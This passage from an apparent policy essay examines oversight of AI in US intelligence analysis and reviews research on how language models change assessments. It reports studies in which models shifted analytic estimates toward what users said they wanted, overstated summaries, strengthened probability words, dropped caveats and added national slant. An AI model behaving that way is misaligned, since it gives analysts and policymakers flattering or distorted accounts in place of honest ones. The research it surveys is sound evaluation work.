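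Congress finds it hard to follow even the agencies' spending, which is much easier to measure than the quality of a judgement. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies have had to produce audited accounts every year since 2014, but that only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed an audit without reservations.

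An inspector general is probably best placed to investigate the port paragraph, because investigators can ask for both drafts and interview the analyst, her manager and the people who approved the tool. Inspectors general are not fully independent, however. To protect vital national security interests, the Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general, but must then explain the decision to the committees.

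The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, wants the law-enforcement powers that his counterparts at cabinet departments have, and the House bill would grant them. Federal News Network quotes his argument that an inspector general with these powers could have "identified misconduct sooner, preserved evidence, protected whistleblowers" in earlier scandals. He was arguing for more authority for himself, but his case is reasonable. The powers would help against an official who lied or destroyed records, but would do little if the agency had never kept the analyst's first draft.

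GAO's recent work shows what an outside auditor can achieve without seeing secret sources. In December 2025 it reported significant problems with the reliability of the data that ODNI collects from agencies on security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee endorsed its recommendations and noted that ODNI had carried out many, though not all, of GAO's earlier ones. Auditors could examine AI in much the same way, for example by checking whether the central registry of models is complete or whether agencies measure how well their tools perform. They would have more trouble judging whether an assessment of "very unlikely" was justified, since that requires the source reports.

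The privacy board is in the worst condition. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One of them was Ed Felten, a computer scientist. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, who was still the sole member in April 2026. Travis LeBlanc, who was also dismissed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board can't conduct business at board level without a quorum.

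The board's staff still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they reviewed Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and largely praised it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who said the report "should not be taken seriously" because it reflected one member's views. The staff may have been right about Section 702, but the board had no other member who could disagree with Williams, and disagreement was one reason for having five members from both parties. Even a full board could not review the port assessment unless it concerned terrorism.

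The surveillance court covers a narrower field than the board but has more power within it, because it can give binding orders. Its judges review the procedures for choosing Section 702 targets and for storing and searching the material collected. If an agency wanted a model to search that material, the judges could require conditions. The court has no authority over how an analyst words a judgement.

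Whistleblowers matter because they may be the only people who know that something is wrong. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence officer can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law covers serious or flagrant problems and violations of law, but not differences of opinion about policy. An analyst could hardly use it to report one altered sentence, but she would have a better case if managers had ignored months of warnings that a tool was making judgements sound more certain.

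An officer who wants to approach the committees directly needs guidance on doing so without breaking secrecy rules. The Senate bill would require inspectors general to provide it within seven days. Wyden welcomed this because it would prevent the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's director from blocking a complaint by withholding the guidance. But he pointed out that the directors would still see the details of complaints, which may deter anyone who fears retaliation. The committee rejected his amendment on whistleblower protections 9 to 8, with every Republican voting against it. Some of those protections had appeared in the committee's bills for the previous five years.

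### What Congress has passed and what it has only proposed

Congress usually passes an intelligence authorisation act each year, which approves spending and attaches rules to it. The fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The fiscal 2027 act is not yet law. According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026), the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the next defence bill, which contains an intelligence act, on 8 December 2026. The proposals in the table come from the versions that the two intelligence committees approved earlier in the year, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any of them since.

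| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Agency heads must track and evaluate how their AI performs | Law |
| Yearly survey of intelligence staff on analytic objectivity | Law |
| Yearly list of papers reported to the Analytic Ombuds or a similar official | Law |
| ICD 203's analytic standards written into statute | Senate committee proposal |
| Review of labels for intelligence "generated or modified by AI" | Senate committee proposal |
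| Reports to the committees on novel uses of AI before deployment | Senate committee proposal |
| Policy on AI agents | Senate committee proposal |
| Chief AI officer for the intelligence community, established by statute | House committee proposal |
| Law-enforcement powers for the community's inspector general | House committee proposal |

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), a copy of the provision on evaluating AI, lists eight qualities that agency heads must assess, including efficacy, transparency and lawfulness. The agency heads don't have to report the results, so an overseer has to know to ask for them.

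The survey is narrower than the Senate committee's original plan for every agency to question its own staff. ODNI must now survey the whole community each year, and five agencies, not including the CIA, must run their own surveys for two years. Staff will answer questions about bias or politicisation, which products are most prone to it and whether they told an ombudsman. The list of disputed papers may be more useful, because a committee that knows which papers drew complaints can ask for the drafts.

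Committees can also give instructions without writing them into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 states that the executive branch "shall comply with" the directions in both committees' reports. Agencies have good reason to obey, since the same committees will consider their budgets again the next year.

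Of the proposals, the review of labels fits the port example best. The word "modified" would cover an analyst's paragraph that a model had tightened. The 2024 framework's wording on analysis "based solely" on AI did not cover this. But the Senate bill would only require the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review existing labeling policies, and Federal News Network reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the officer's job.

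Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote several of the AI provisions. According to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, his amendment would ensure that "all outputs from an AI system" carry a visible label. The committee's report describes a narrower requirement, which applies to systems used to develop or inform lethal targeting. A political assessment would not need the label unless someone used it for that purpose.

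If Congress wrote ICD 203 into statute, the Director of National Intelligence could no longer rewrite its standards without Congress's approval. An analyst whose agency ignored the standards could also report a violation of law, which would be harder to dismiss as a professional disagreement.

### Executive Order 12333 and models that learn

Most existing oversight of intelligence agencies concerns information about Americans. The main rules come from Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. It allows agencies to collect, keep or share information about "US persons" only under guidelines that the Attorney General has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies.

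Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that these rules assume information moves in separate, traceable units. An agency collects a document, stores it, shares it and eventually deletes it, and an overseer can check each step. Feldman thinks a trained model breaks this assumption because it contains no file that anyone can open or delete.

In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on how the old rules apply to such models. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the model's training data if it can't recover that data in its original form. Feldman supports this part, but he objects to how the guidance treats models that an agency trains further on its own protected data. In that case, the guidance requires agencies to follow their rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that data.

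He tests this against the Defense Department's guidelines, which generally let an agency keep information about a US person for up to five years before evaluating whether it needs the information. Suppose an agency trained a model on 100,000 reports and then had to delete the details of an American named in one of them. A clerk could remove that report from a database in seconds, but engineers can reliably remove its influence from the model only by retraining it without the report.

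The rules on sharing cause similar trouble. Taken literally, they might require everyone who uses the model to have permission to see all 100,000 reports, even if the model never repeated any of them. There is also no way to share only part of what a model has learned. An officer searching unevaluated data for US persons' information must write a justification and keep the search narrow. The guidance indicates that each prompt to a further-trained model may count as a search of its training data, so an officer who asked it to shorten a paragraph might need to justify searching reports she had no interest in.

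Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid the problem by not training models at all. Agencies would then depend on commercial models they can't fully inspect, which would be bad for overseers too. He acknowledges that the guidance applies the rules only "where applicable", which might leave some room, but he doubts the lawyers would risk relying on that phrase. ODNI promised to review the guidance every six months but has not published a revision. The guidance, like ICD 505, may no longer be in force after NSPM-11.

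Feldman's diagnosis is convincing, especially on deletion, but his remedy is more open to question. He proposes a "safe harbour" for models that agencies have tested and filtered to stop them disclosing personal details, so that the rules would depend on what the user sees. But models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and he accepts that none of the safeguards is perfect. Someone also has to confirm that a model qualifies. If the agency that built it decides alone, the safe harbour would replace one of the few rules an outsider can enforce with the agency's word. An inspector general or a restored privacy board could check the tests instead, though he doesn't propose this.

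### Why retrieval fits the old rules better

Feldman accepts that the old rules are easier to apply to retrieval, because the documents stay in a database. An agency can delete the report that names the American, and the system won't fetch it again. The agency can also record every search.

Those records let overseers count searches. The government publishes how often the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans. According to Nextgov, there were more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. No one could count how often a trained model used information about Americans from its training data.

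Retrieval still leaves some problems. Deleting a report doesn't delete the summaries a model has already written from it, which analysts may have pasted into other papers. The search index may also hold a copy of the text. An AI agent might run 40 searches to answer one question, but the rules are written as if a person had a reason for each search. An agency could count this as one search or 40, so its published totals would mean little unless it explained how it counted.

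Feldman also warns that retrieval can be slower and may not perform as well as a model trained for the task. Agencies may therefore combine the two methods, which would bring back the problems with training. None of these rules would have helped with the port paragraph, because they protect information about Americans and the analyst's three reports were about a foreign government.

### EPIC's criticism of NSPM-11

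The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published its response to NSPM-11 four days after Trump signed it. EPIC mainly objects that the memorandum requires agencies to respect privacy and civil liberties but, unlike the 2024 framework, gives little guidance on how. This makes oversight harder, because an inspector general can check whether an agency completed a required risk assessment much more easily than whether the agency's actions were "consistent with" civil liberties.

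EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to laws protecting the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many non-citizens, such as permanent residents. The President can't remove statutory or constitutional rights by leaving people out of a memorandum, and Executive Order 12333 still protects permanent residents. But staff who read only the memorandum may take less care with a permanent resident's information, and the resident would be unlikely to find out.

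### The case against more outside checking

Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Drafts are especially sensitive because they can show what the analysts didn't know and which sources they doubted. Supporters reply that committee staff and inspectors general already handle such secrets. They add that these readers can see drafts at the agency instead of taking copies away, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

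The objection that agency leaders raise most openly is that outside checks cause delay. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach." The objection applies more to advance approval than to most of the checks described here. Inspectors general and auditors usually do their work afterwards, and the Senate's proposed reports on novel uses would inform the committees without giving them a veto. Still, an agency might postpone a useful tool to avoid awkward questions about it.

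Overseers may also lack the skills to understand what they find. An investigator who can't design a test of an editing tool has to rely on the agency's test and its explanation of the results. The privacy board (PCLOB) lost its computer scientist in 2025. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that September, reported that the board did not use AI covered by the government's rules and didn't expect to. This lack of expertise is a good reason to hire technical staff but a weaker reason to let the agencies check themselves, particularly if their own managers understand the models no better.

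One objection is that outside checks would change how analysts write. An analyst who expects a committee to read her drafts may add caveats she doesn't believe in, or settle difficult questions by telephone. The FBI's experience gives this some support. The privacy board's staff suggested that the fall in searches for Americans' information might reflect hesitation, and that officers could miss threats as a result. But the FBI had admitted to improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and the racial justice protests of 2020. Some of the fall was presumably what Congress had wanted, but we can't tell how much from the totals.

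Overseers could reduce the pressure on analysts by examining the tools instead of the people. An inspector general might ask for 1,000 paragraphs before and after editing, with the analysts' names removed, and count how many stated a different probability afterwards. No one would need to defend a particular draft, and the agency would have to explain only why it had approved a tool that strengthened the judgements in, say, 80 of the 1,000 paragraphs.

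Outside overseers also have political interests. Members of Congress may want an assessment to support their party as much as any agency head does, and the Senate committee's party-line votes suggest its members don't always agree on what needs investigating. Moving a decision outside the agency makes it more independent of the agency, but politics may still influence it.

### How three allies do it

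Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a group of other senior judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has done so, a power that most American overseers lack. The commissioner's inspectors also examine how the agencies use their powers, and agency staff must give them the documents they need. If the commissioner finds a serious error that caused someone significant harm, he must tell that person when doing so is in the public interest. This partly answers the complaint that people can't object to what they never learn about. But the commissioner oversees the use of surveillance and similar powers, so he would have little reason to examine the wording of the port assessment.

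Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which Parliament created in 2019, has a wider remit. It can review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department, so its mandate would let it follow a model from its purchase to its use in a finished paper. It has a right to almost all the information it considers relevant, with confidential cabinet documents the main exception. But ministers can reject its recommendations.

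Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security is closer to an American inspector general but works outside the agencies. The Inspector-General can require officers to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and can examine whether they acted properly as well as legally. In the port case, approving a tool that alters judgements would probably break no Australian law, but the Inspector-General could ask whether it was proper to keep using the tool after analysts had complained.

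## Does a model change what an assessment says?

An inspector investigating such complaints would first want to know how often the tool changes a judgement. No US intelligence agency has published that figure. Researchers outside government have tested many of the ways a tool could change a judgement, using scientific papers, invented data and imaginary crises instead of classified reports.

### Seven kinds of editorialising

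The edits to the port paragraph included two kinds of editorialising, strengthening a probability word and dropping a caveat. The table lists five more kinds, with examples from the same invented case.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Added judgement | "Ministers discussed a closure" becomes "ministers discussed a closure to put pressure on the dockworkers" |
| Shifted probability word | "Unlikely" becomes "very unlikely" |
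| Dropped caveat or dissent | A sentence recording another agency's disagreement disappears |
| Agreement with the user's apparent view | The analyst mentions that her manager expects the port to stay open, and the draft concludes that it will |
| Unrequested moral or policy comment | The draft adds that Washington should urge the government to keep the port open |
| National or political slant | A closure is a "safety measure" if an ally orders it and "coercion" if a rival does |
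| Confident guess | No report gives the number of berths, but the draft states that there are 12 |

An analyst can find an added judgement, a changed word or an invented number by comparing the model's text with her own draft and sources. Slant and a tendency to agree with the user are harder to find this way, because each draft may look reasonable by itself. To detect them, someone has to repeat the request with a different country, or a different hint about the user's view, and compare the drafts.

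### Summaries that overstate their sources

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models keep a text's qualifications when they summarise it. Ten models summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee then checked the summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion: those that dropped a quantity, so that "most patients in the trial" became "patients", those that moved a finding from the past tense to the present, and those that turned a finding into advice.

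The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models with medical experts who had summarised the same articles for a professional digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

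ChatGPT-4o drew broad conclusions more often when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 of its summaries after a plain request, and in 80 after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. An analyst who adds "be careful not to overstate anything" to a prompt may therefore get less protection than she expects.

The odds for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were 39 times those for the original abstracts, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference from the abstracts. Setting the models to produce their least random output cut the odds by 76 per cent. An agency could therefore reduce the problem by testing models and settings before choosing them.

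These models date from early 2025 or before. A change of tense often matters in intelligence writing, though it can be harmless elsewhere. "Three weeks ago, officials were assigning berths" describes an old report, whereas "officials are assigning berths" presents the same information as current. Turning a finding into advice is also a problem, because US analytic standards forbid shaping a judgement to favour a policy.

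### What models mean by "unlikely"

US analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of 20 to 45 per cent. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several earlier studies, in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 20 per cent, the bottom of that range. They took "very unlikely" to mean about 12 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 31 per cent. A model that follows ordinary usage might well choose "somewhat unlikely" for a chance of about 30 per cent, although the phrase isn't on the official scale.

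*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 probability words, ten times per word, and compared the answers with a standard set of human results. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities. They put "possible" at about 51 per cent on average, against 37 per cent for people. The paper found weak evidence that the upward shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

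This shift might bring a model's use of "unlikely" closer to the official meaning, but it could still mislead a reader who uses the word in its everyday sense. If the model writes "unlikely" for a 30 per cent chance, that reader may take it to mean 20 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave numbers that differed from the originals by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Four small models had average errors of more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering "50" every time. These results matter for agencies that run small models on their own isolated machines. Even a five-point error can change the term used in a judgement, since 22 per cent is "unlikely" on the official scale and 17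 per cent is "very unlikely".

Context makes a model's interpretation of probability words less predictable. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. People did this too, but much less. A model's general knowledge about ports could therefore affect how it interprets an analyst's "unlikely", even if her secret reports contradict that knowledge.

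The figures from Petridis and colleagues show that an agency can't assume a model uses the official scale unless it has checked. They tested words outside any document, so they didn't measure how often an editing tool would replace "unlikely" with "very unlikely".

### Leading instructions and "Intelligence Without Integrity"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce answers that match what the user seems to think or want. Earlier experiments mostly tested whether models agreed with users' stated opinions. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether merely stating a goal could change the result of a data analysis.

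The researchers invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. Merging gradually raised prices by 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six departments was 4.17 per cent by the end of the period. The researchers added seasonal patterns, missing records and random shocks so that a simple comparison of prices before and after the mergers would mislead.

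Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data and could run code. Each received three versions of the task. The first was neutral and asked the model to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second stated that the user wanted "to show" that they do, and the third that they do not. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's models because of their cost. They then repeated everything with the same figures relabelled as shop revenues, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

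They scored each model in two ways:

- **Intelligence** is accuracy under the neutral instruction. It measures how close the model's estimates for the six departments came to the true effects.
- **Integrity** is stability under pressure. It measures how far the estimates fell when the user wanted to show no price rise, as a share of the neutral estimates. A model that estimated 4 per cent when asked neutrally and 1 per cent under pressure would have given up three-quarters of its finding, for a score of −0.75. A model that didn't move would score zero.

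The models that were most accurate under the neutral instruction often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no increase. Instructions to show an increase tended to raise estimates. The same pattern appeared in the shop data, and newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable.

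Some of the analyses also used different methods. Few runs allowed for the gradual build-up of the price rises, and leading models instructed to show an increase produced a disproportionate share of those that did. Allowing for the build-up was the right choice, but it makes the effect look larger. A reviewer who read only one such analysis would see a defensible method and have no reason to suspect that the instruction had influenced it.

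The evidence that leading instructions can sway capable models is stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and stability. The evidence for the trade-off comes from 14 models from four companies. The integrity score also has flaws, because a poor model can score well by giving the same wrong answer every time, and the score becomes erratic when a model's neutral estimate is close to zero. But the top models' answers moved away from the known correct answer across repeated runs and in both versions of the data, so the effect is unlikely to be chance.

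One objection is that "I want to show" asks for a one-sided case, so the models simply did what the user asked. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant might present the findings sympathetically but should not change the estimate. Intelligence officers do sometimes ask for one-sided arguments, for example to test a colleague's view, but such an argument might end up in a paper as the agency's own judgement. A manager who tells an analyst "we need something showing the port will stay open" may not realise that the phrase could affect the answer if the analyst pastes it into the tool.

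Allen and Peterson suggest asking the same question in neutral, supportive and sceptical terms and comparing the answers. An analyst could do this for the port in a few minutes. If the three drafts gave different probabilities from the same three reports, she would know not to rely on any of the drafts.

### Advice that varies by model and country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the data company Scale AI tested what models recommend in foreign policy crises. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They changed the countries in each scenario to produce 66,473 questions for seven models.

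Only the escalation results differed significantly between models. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were the most likely to recommend force, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least likely. Recommendations also varied by country. Given a choice between force and restraint, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers eight models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

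CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* emphasises the risk from Chinese models. It reports that Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time in the original test, and that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time in a follow-up on nuclear crises. But it acknowledges that two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory as Qwen2 in the original test. A model's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a crisis.

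These scenarios have no agreed right answers, so Jensen and colleagues measured differences rather than errors. They also tested recommendations, which an assessment should not normally contain. The results matter most for a chatbot that answers policymakers' questions directly, because a policymaker may well ask "is the port likely to close?" and then "what should we do about it?"

An experiment on how models evaluate proposals comes closer to analysts' work. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two policies from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The policies stayed the same, and only the foreign power that supported them changed. He ran each combination ten times, first asking for a number alone and then for a number with a short justification. The average scores were:

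| Model | US | China | Russia | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Chupilkin accepts that lower scores for Chinese or Russian backing can be reasonable, since an analyst might reasonably worry about who would control a shared cyber system. He objects that the models made the adjustment without being asked and without disclosing how much it affected the scores. An analyst who wanted an evaluation of the policy itself would get one that also reflected a judgement about its sponsor.

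DeepSeek's results are a problem for anyone who hopes to make models accountable by asking for explanations. It treated the four backers almost equally until it had to give reasons, and then its score for Russian backing fell by 33 points. A tester would have missed this slant by asking only for numbers, but would have underestimated Gemini's by always asking for reasons.

### Where the slant comes from

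A language model first learns from a huge collection of text (pre-training). Its developer then uses examples and ratings to teach it how to answer users (post-training). Many researchers had assumed that national slant comes from the pre-training text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small, freely downloadable models before and after post-training. They asked each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute, and swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any effect of name order.

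After post-training, six of the seven models had moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral towards China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The others moved much less, and with only seven models, the pattern could be chance. The method may also have missed preferences that existed before post-training but didn't show up in multiple-choice answers. Still, the Qwen result shows that a supplier's post-training can add a strong slant, whether or not the supplier intended it.

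The language of a question can also change a model's answer. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers asked in French. A separate study, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), found that changing only the language shifted three models' answers on geopolitical disputes. Two analysts who ask the same tool the same question, one in English and one in Russian, might therefore start from different drafts.

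But slant doesn't always favour the developer's government. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), models "voted" on 5,555 contested United Nations resolutions. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of them and DeepSeek 37.8 per cent. GPT-5 also supported 96.1 per cent of the resolutions that the United States had opposed and China and Russia had backed. Chupilkin suggests that model output reflects the principles states profess, which are common in public text, more closely than what states actually do. That would be a serious weakness in an intelligence tool, because much of an analyst's work is noticing where the two differ.

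### Confident guesses

A model that lacks a fact can guess or decline to answer, and asking for a confidence rating may not reveal a guess. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Tanneru and colleagues in which models nearly always gave ratings close to the maximum, whether or not their answers were correct.

A count of correct answers doesn't show how often a model guesses. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and declines four, while another answers 40 correctly, gets seven wrong and declines 53. The two make a similar number of errors, but the second declines much more often when it doesn't know the answer.

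For an intelligence agency, that difference may matter more than the number of correct answers, because secret questions often have no answer in the files. If no report gives the number of berths at the port, saying so is useful and might prompt someone to find out. Retrieval should help, but a model may still guess when the search finds nothing.

### The rules on ideological bias

NSPM-11 forbids using AI to "embed ideological bias", but the White House doesn't define the term. The word "embed" suggests a deliberate act, so the ban may not cover a slant that a supplier introduced by accident. As far as the law permits, officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly break the memorandum's policies.

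An earlier order for the whole government is more detailed. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

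The first principle would help with the port paragraph, since the model deleted a statement of uncertainty from it. The second would not, because making a forecast stronger isn't partisan. The second principle also leaves room for sycophancy, because its exception covers partisan conclusions that a user asks for.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models and obtain basic documents, such as the supplier's description of the model and its known risks. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and details of any training done abroad. Agencies had until March 2026 to give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.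 The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

None of this binds national security systems. The order allowed exceptions for them, and the Office of Management and Budget only "encouraged" agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The rule on acknowledging uncertainty therefore applies to a model that summarises public comments on a farming regulation, but not automatically to one that summarises reports on a foreign army. The governance policy due under NSPM-11 could change that.

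Even for civilian agencies, the checks depend heavily on suppliers. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate their own models and doesn't require independent tests. She also argues that users' complaints will mostly reach the supplier, which decides whether to act. She overstates this second point a little, because agencies must set up their own reporting procedures. She is more convincing when she complains that the documents have no minimum level of detail, so a company could comply while revealing very little.

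### How to measure neutrality, and who would decide

The most common test uses paired prompts. A tester asks the same question twice, changing only the party or country, and compares the answers. This works well when the name shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a model shows slant if it summarises the same report about a port closure more harshly when the port is Chinese than when it is French.

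The test is less useful when the name should matter. A government with a long record of honest statements and one with a record of lying might issue the same denial, and an analyst would be wrong to give both denials equal weight. Someone has to judge the two governments' records to decide how much the weights should differ, and people accuse models of slanting this kind of judgement.

A simpler standard for edits and summaries is that they should express the same judgement as the analyst's draft or the source, with the same certainty and caveats. A tester can apply this without any view on foreign policy. Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Over many questions, events labelled "unlikely" in a model's forecasts should happen 20 to 45 per cent of the time. Forecasting tests take longer, and they can't be used for questions about motives or blame, which may never have a confirmed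 answer.

CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* proposes that the Defense Department and the intelligence community build tests for foreign policy tasks, partly to anticipate model behaviour that might complicate efforts to advance US interests. Jensen and colleagues similarly suggest adjusting models to fit an institution's objectives. Such adjustment is sensible for a planning tool but risky for an analytic one. Analysts may need to tell the President that his policy is failing, and a model adjusted to support that policy might soften their assessment.

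Who sets the test therefore matters as much as the method. Suppliers know their models best but want to sell them. Agency heads can test on secret material but answer to a President who may prefer certain conclusions. Members of Congress would bring their own parties' views. One workable arrangement is for career analysts to write the questions, an inspector general's staff to run the test, and the congressional intelligence committees to see the results. People with different politics could also check whether each question has a fair answer before the test is run. They would probably disagree about some questions on motives and blame, but seldom about whether a summary had dropped a caveat.

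### People slant too

Human analysts also hedge, defer to superiors and become attached to a theory. Allen and Peterson describe an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) in which 29 teams of researchers, under no pressure to reach a particular answer, analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from a slightly negative effect to a nearly threefold increase in the odds, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences.

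Some of the experiments also make models look good. In tests by Petridis and colleagues, the average probabilities that models gave for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 per cent, against 85 per cent for people. Opposite words should add up to about 100, so the models were more consistent. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models overstated more than experts did, but those experts were writing carefully for a medical digest, and a tired analyst with 400 reports to work through might do worse.

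A model can also point out what a person has missed, such as the port paragraph's lack of an alternative. If the analyst had asked for the best case against her judgement, a model could have combined the two reports of a possible closure and suggested that ministers were waiting for a pretext. The suggestion might be wrong, but she could check it against the sources before deciding whether to use it. This is safer than editing because the model's contribution stays separate from her text.

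Human editors make errors too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a model. But 50 editors have different habits, so some of their errors cancel out, while a shared model that tends to remove caveats will remove them across the whole agency.

### What carries over to classified work

All these experiments used public or invented material, and most used models that suppliers have since replaced. The findings on summaries and probability words probably apply best to classified work, because they concern how models handle language, and classified reports use much the same language as public ones. The size of the effects may differ, because intelligence reports have standard formats and explicit descriptions of sources. These might help a model keep the caveats, or they might give it more caveats to omit.

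The finding on leading instructions probably also applies here, since analysts often know what their superiors hope to hear. But Allen and Peterson used a table of numbers with a single correct answer. A model weighing three conflicting reports has more room to vary its answer, which could make it easier to sway, though requiring it to cite a report for every sentence might limit this effect.

The foreign policy results are the least certain guide to classified work. They mostly come from short questions with no supporting documents, and a detailed secret report might affect a model's answer more than what it learned in training. Agencies may also use versions whose post-training or standing instructions differ from the public ones, which could change the direction and size of the slant.

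A trial inside an agency could settle much of this. Researchers with clearances could take old assessments on subjects where the outcome is now known, along with the analysts' drafts and the reports behind them. They would randomly assign each paragraph to a human editor or to the model the agency uses, with the same instruction to shorten it. For part of the sample, the instruction would include a hint that a senior official expected a particular answer. Experienced analysts would then record every change in probability, caveats, dissent and judgement, without knowing whether a person or the model had edited the paragraph.

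The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose human editors changed the meaning of 2 per cent of paragraphs and the model did so in 5 per cent. The researchers would need about 590 paragraphs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to repeat the trial when the supplier updated the model. An agency could publish the percentages without revealing any of the text.

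## Do human reviewers catch the changes?

If such a trial found that a model changed the meaning of 5 per cent of the paragraphs it edited, the harm would depend on how many of those changes a human reviewer corrected before the paragraphs reached a reader. Every view of accountability relies on that reviewer at some point.

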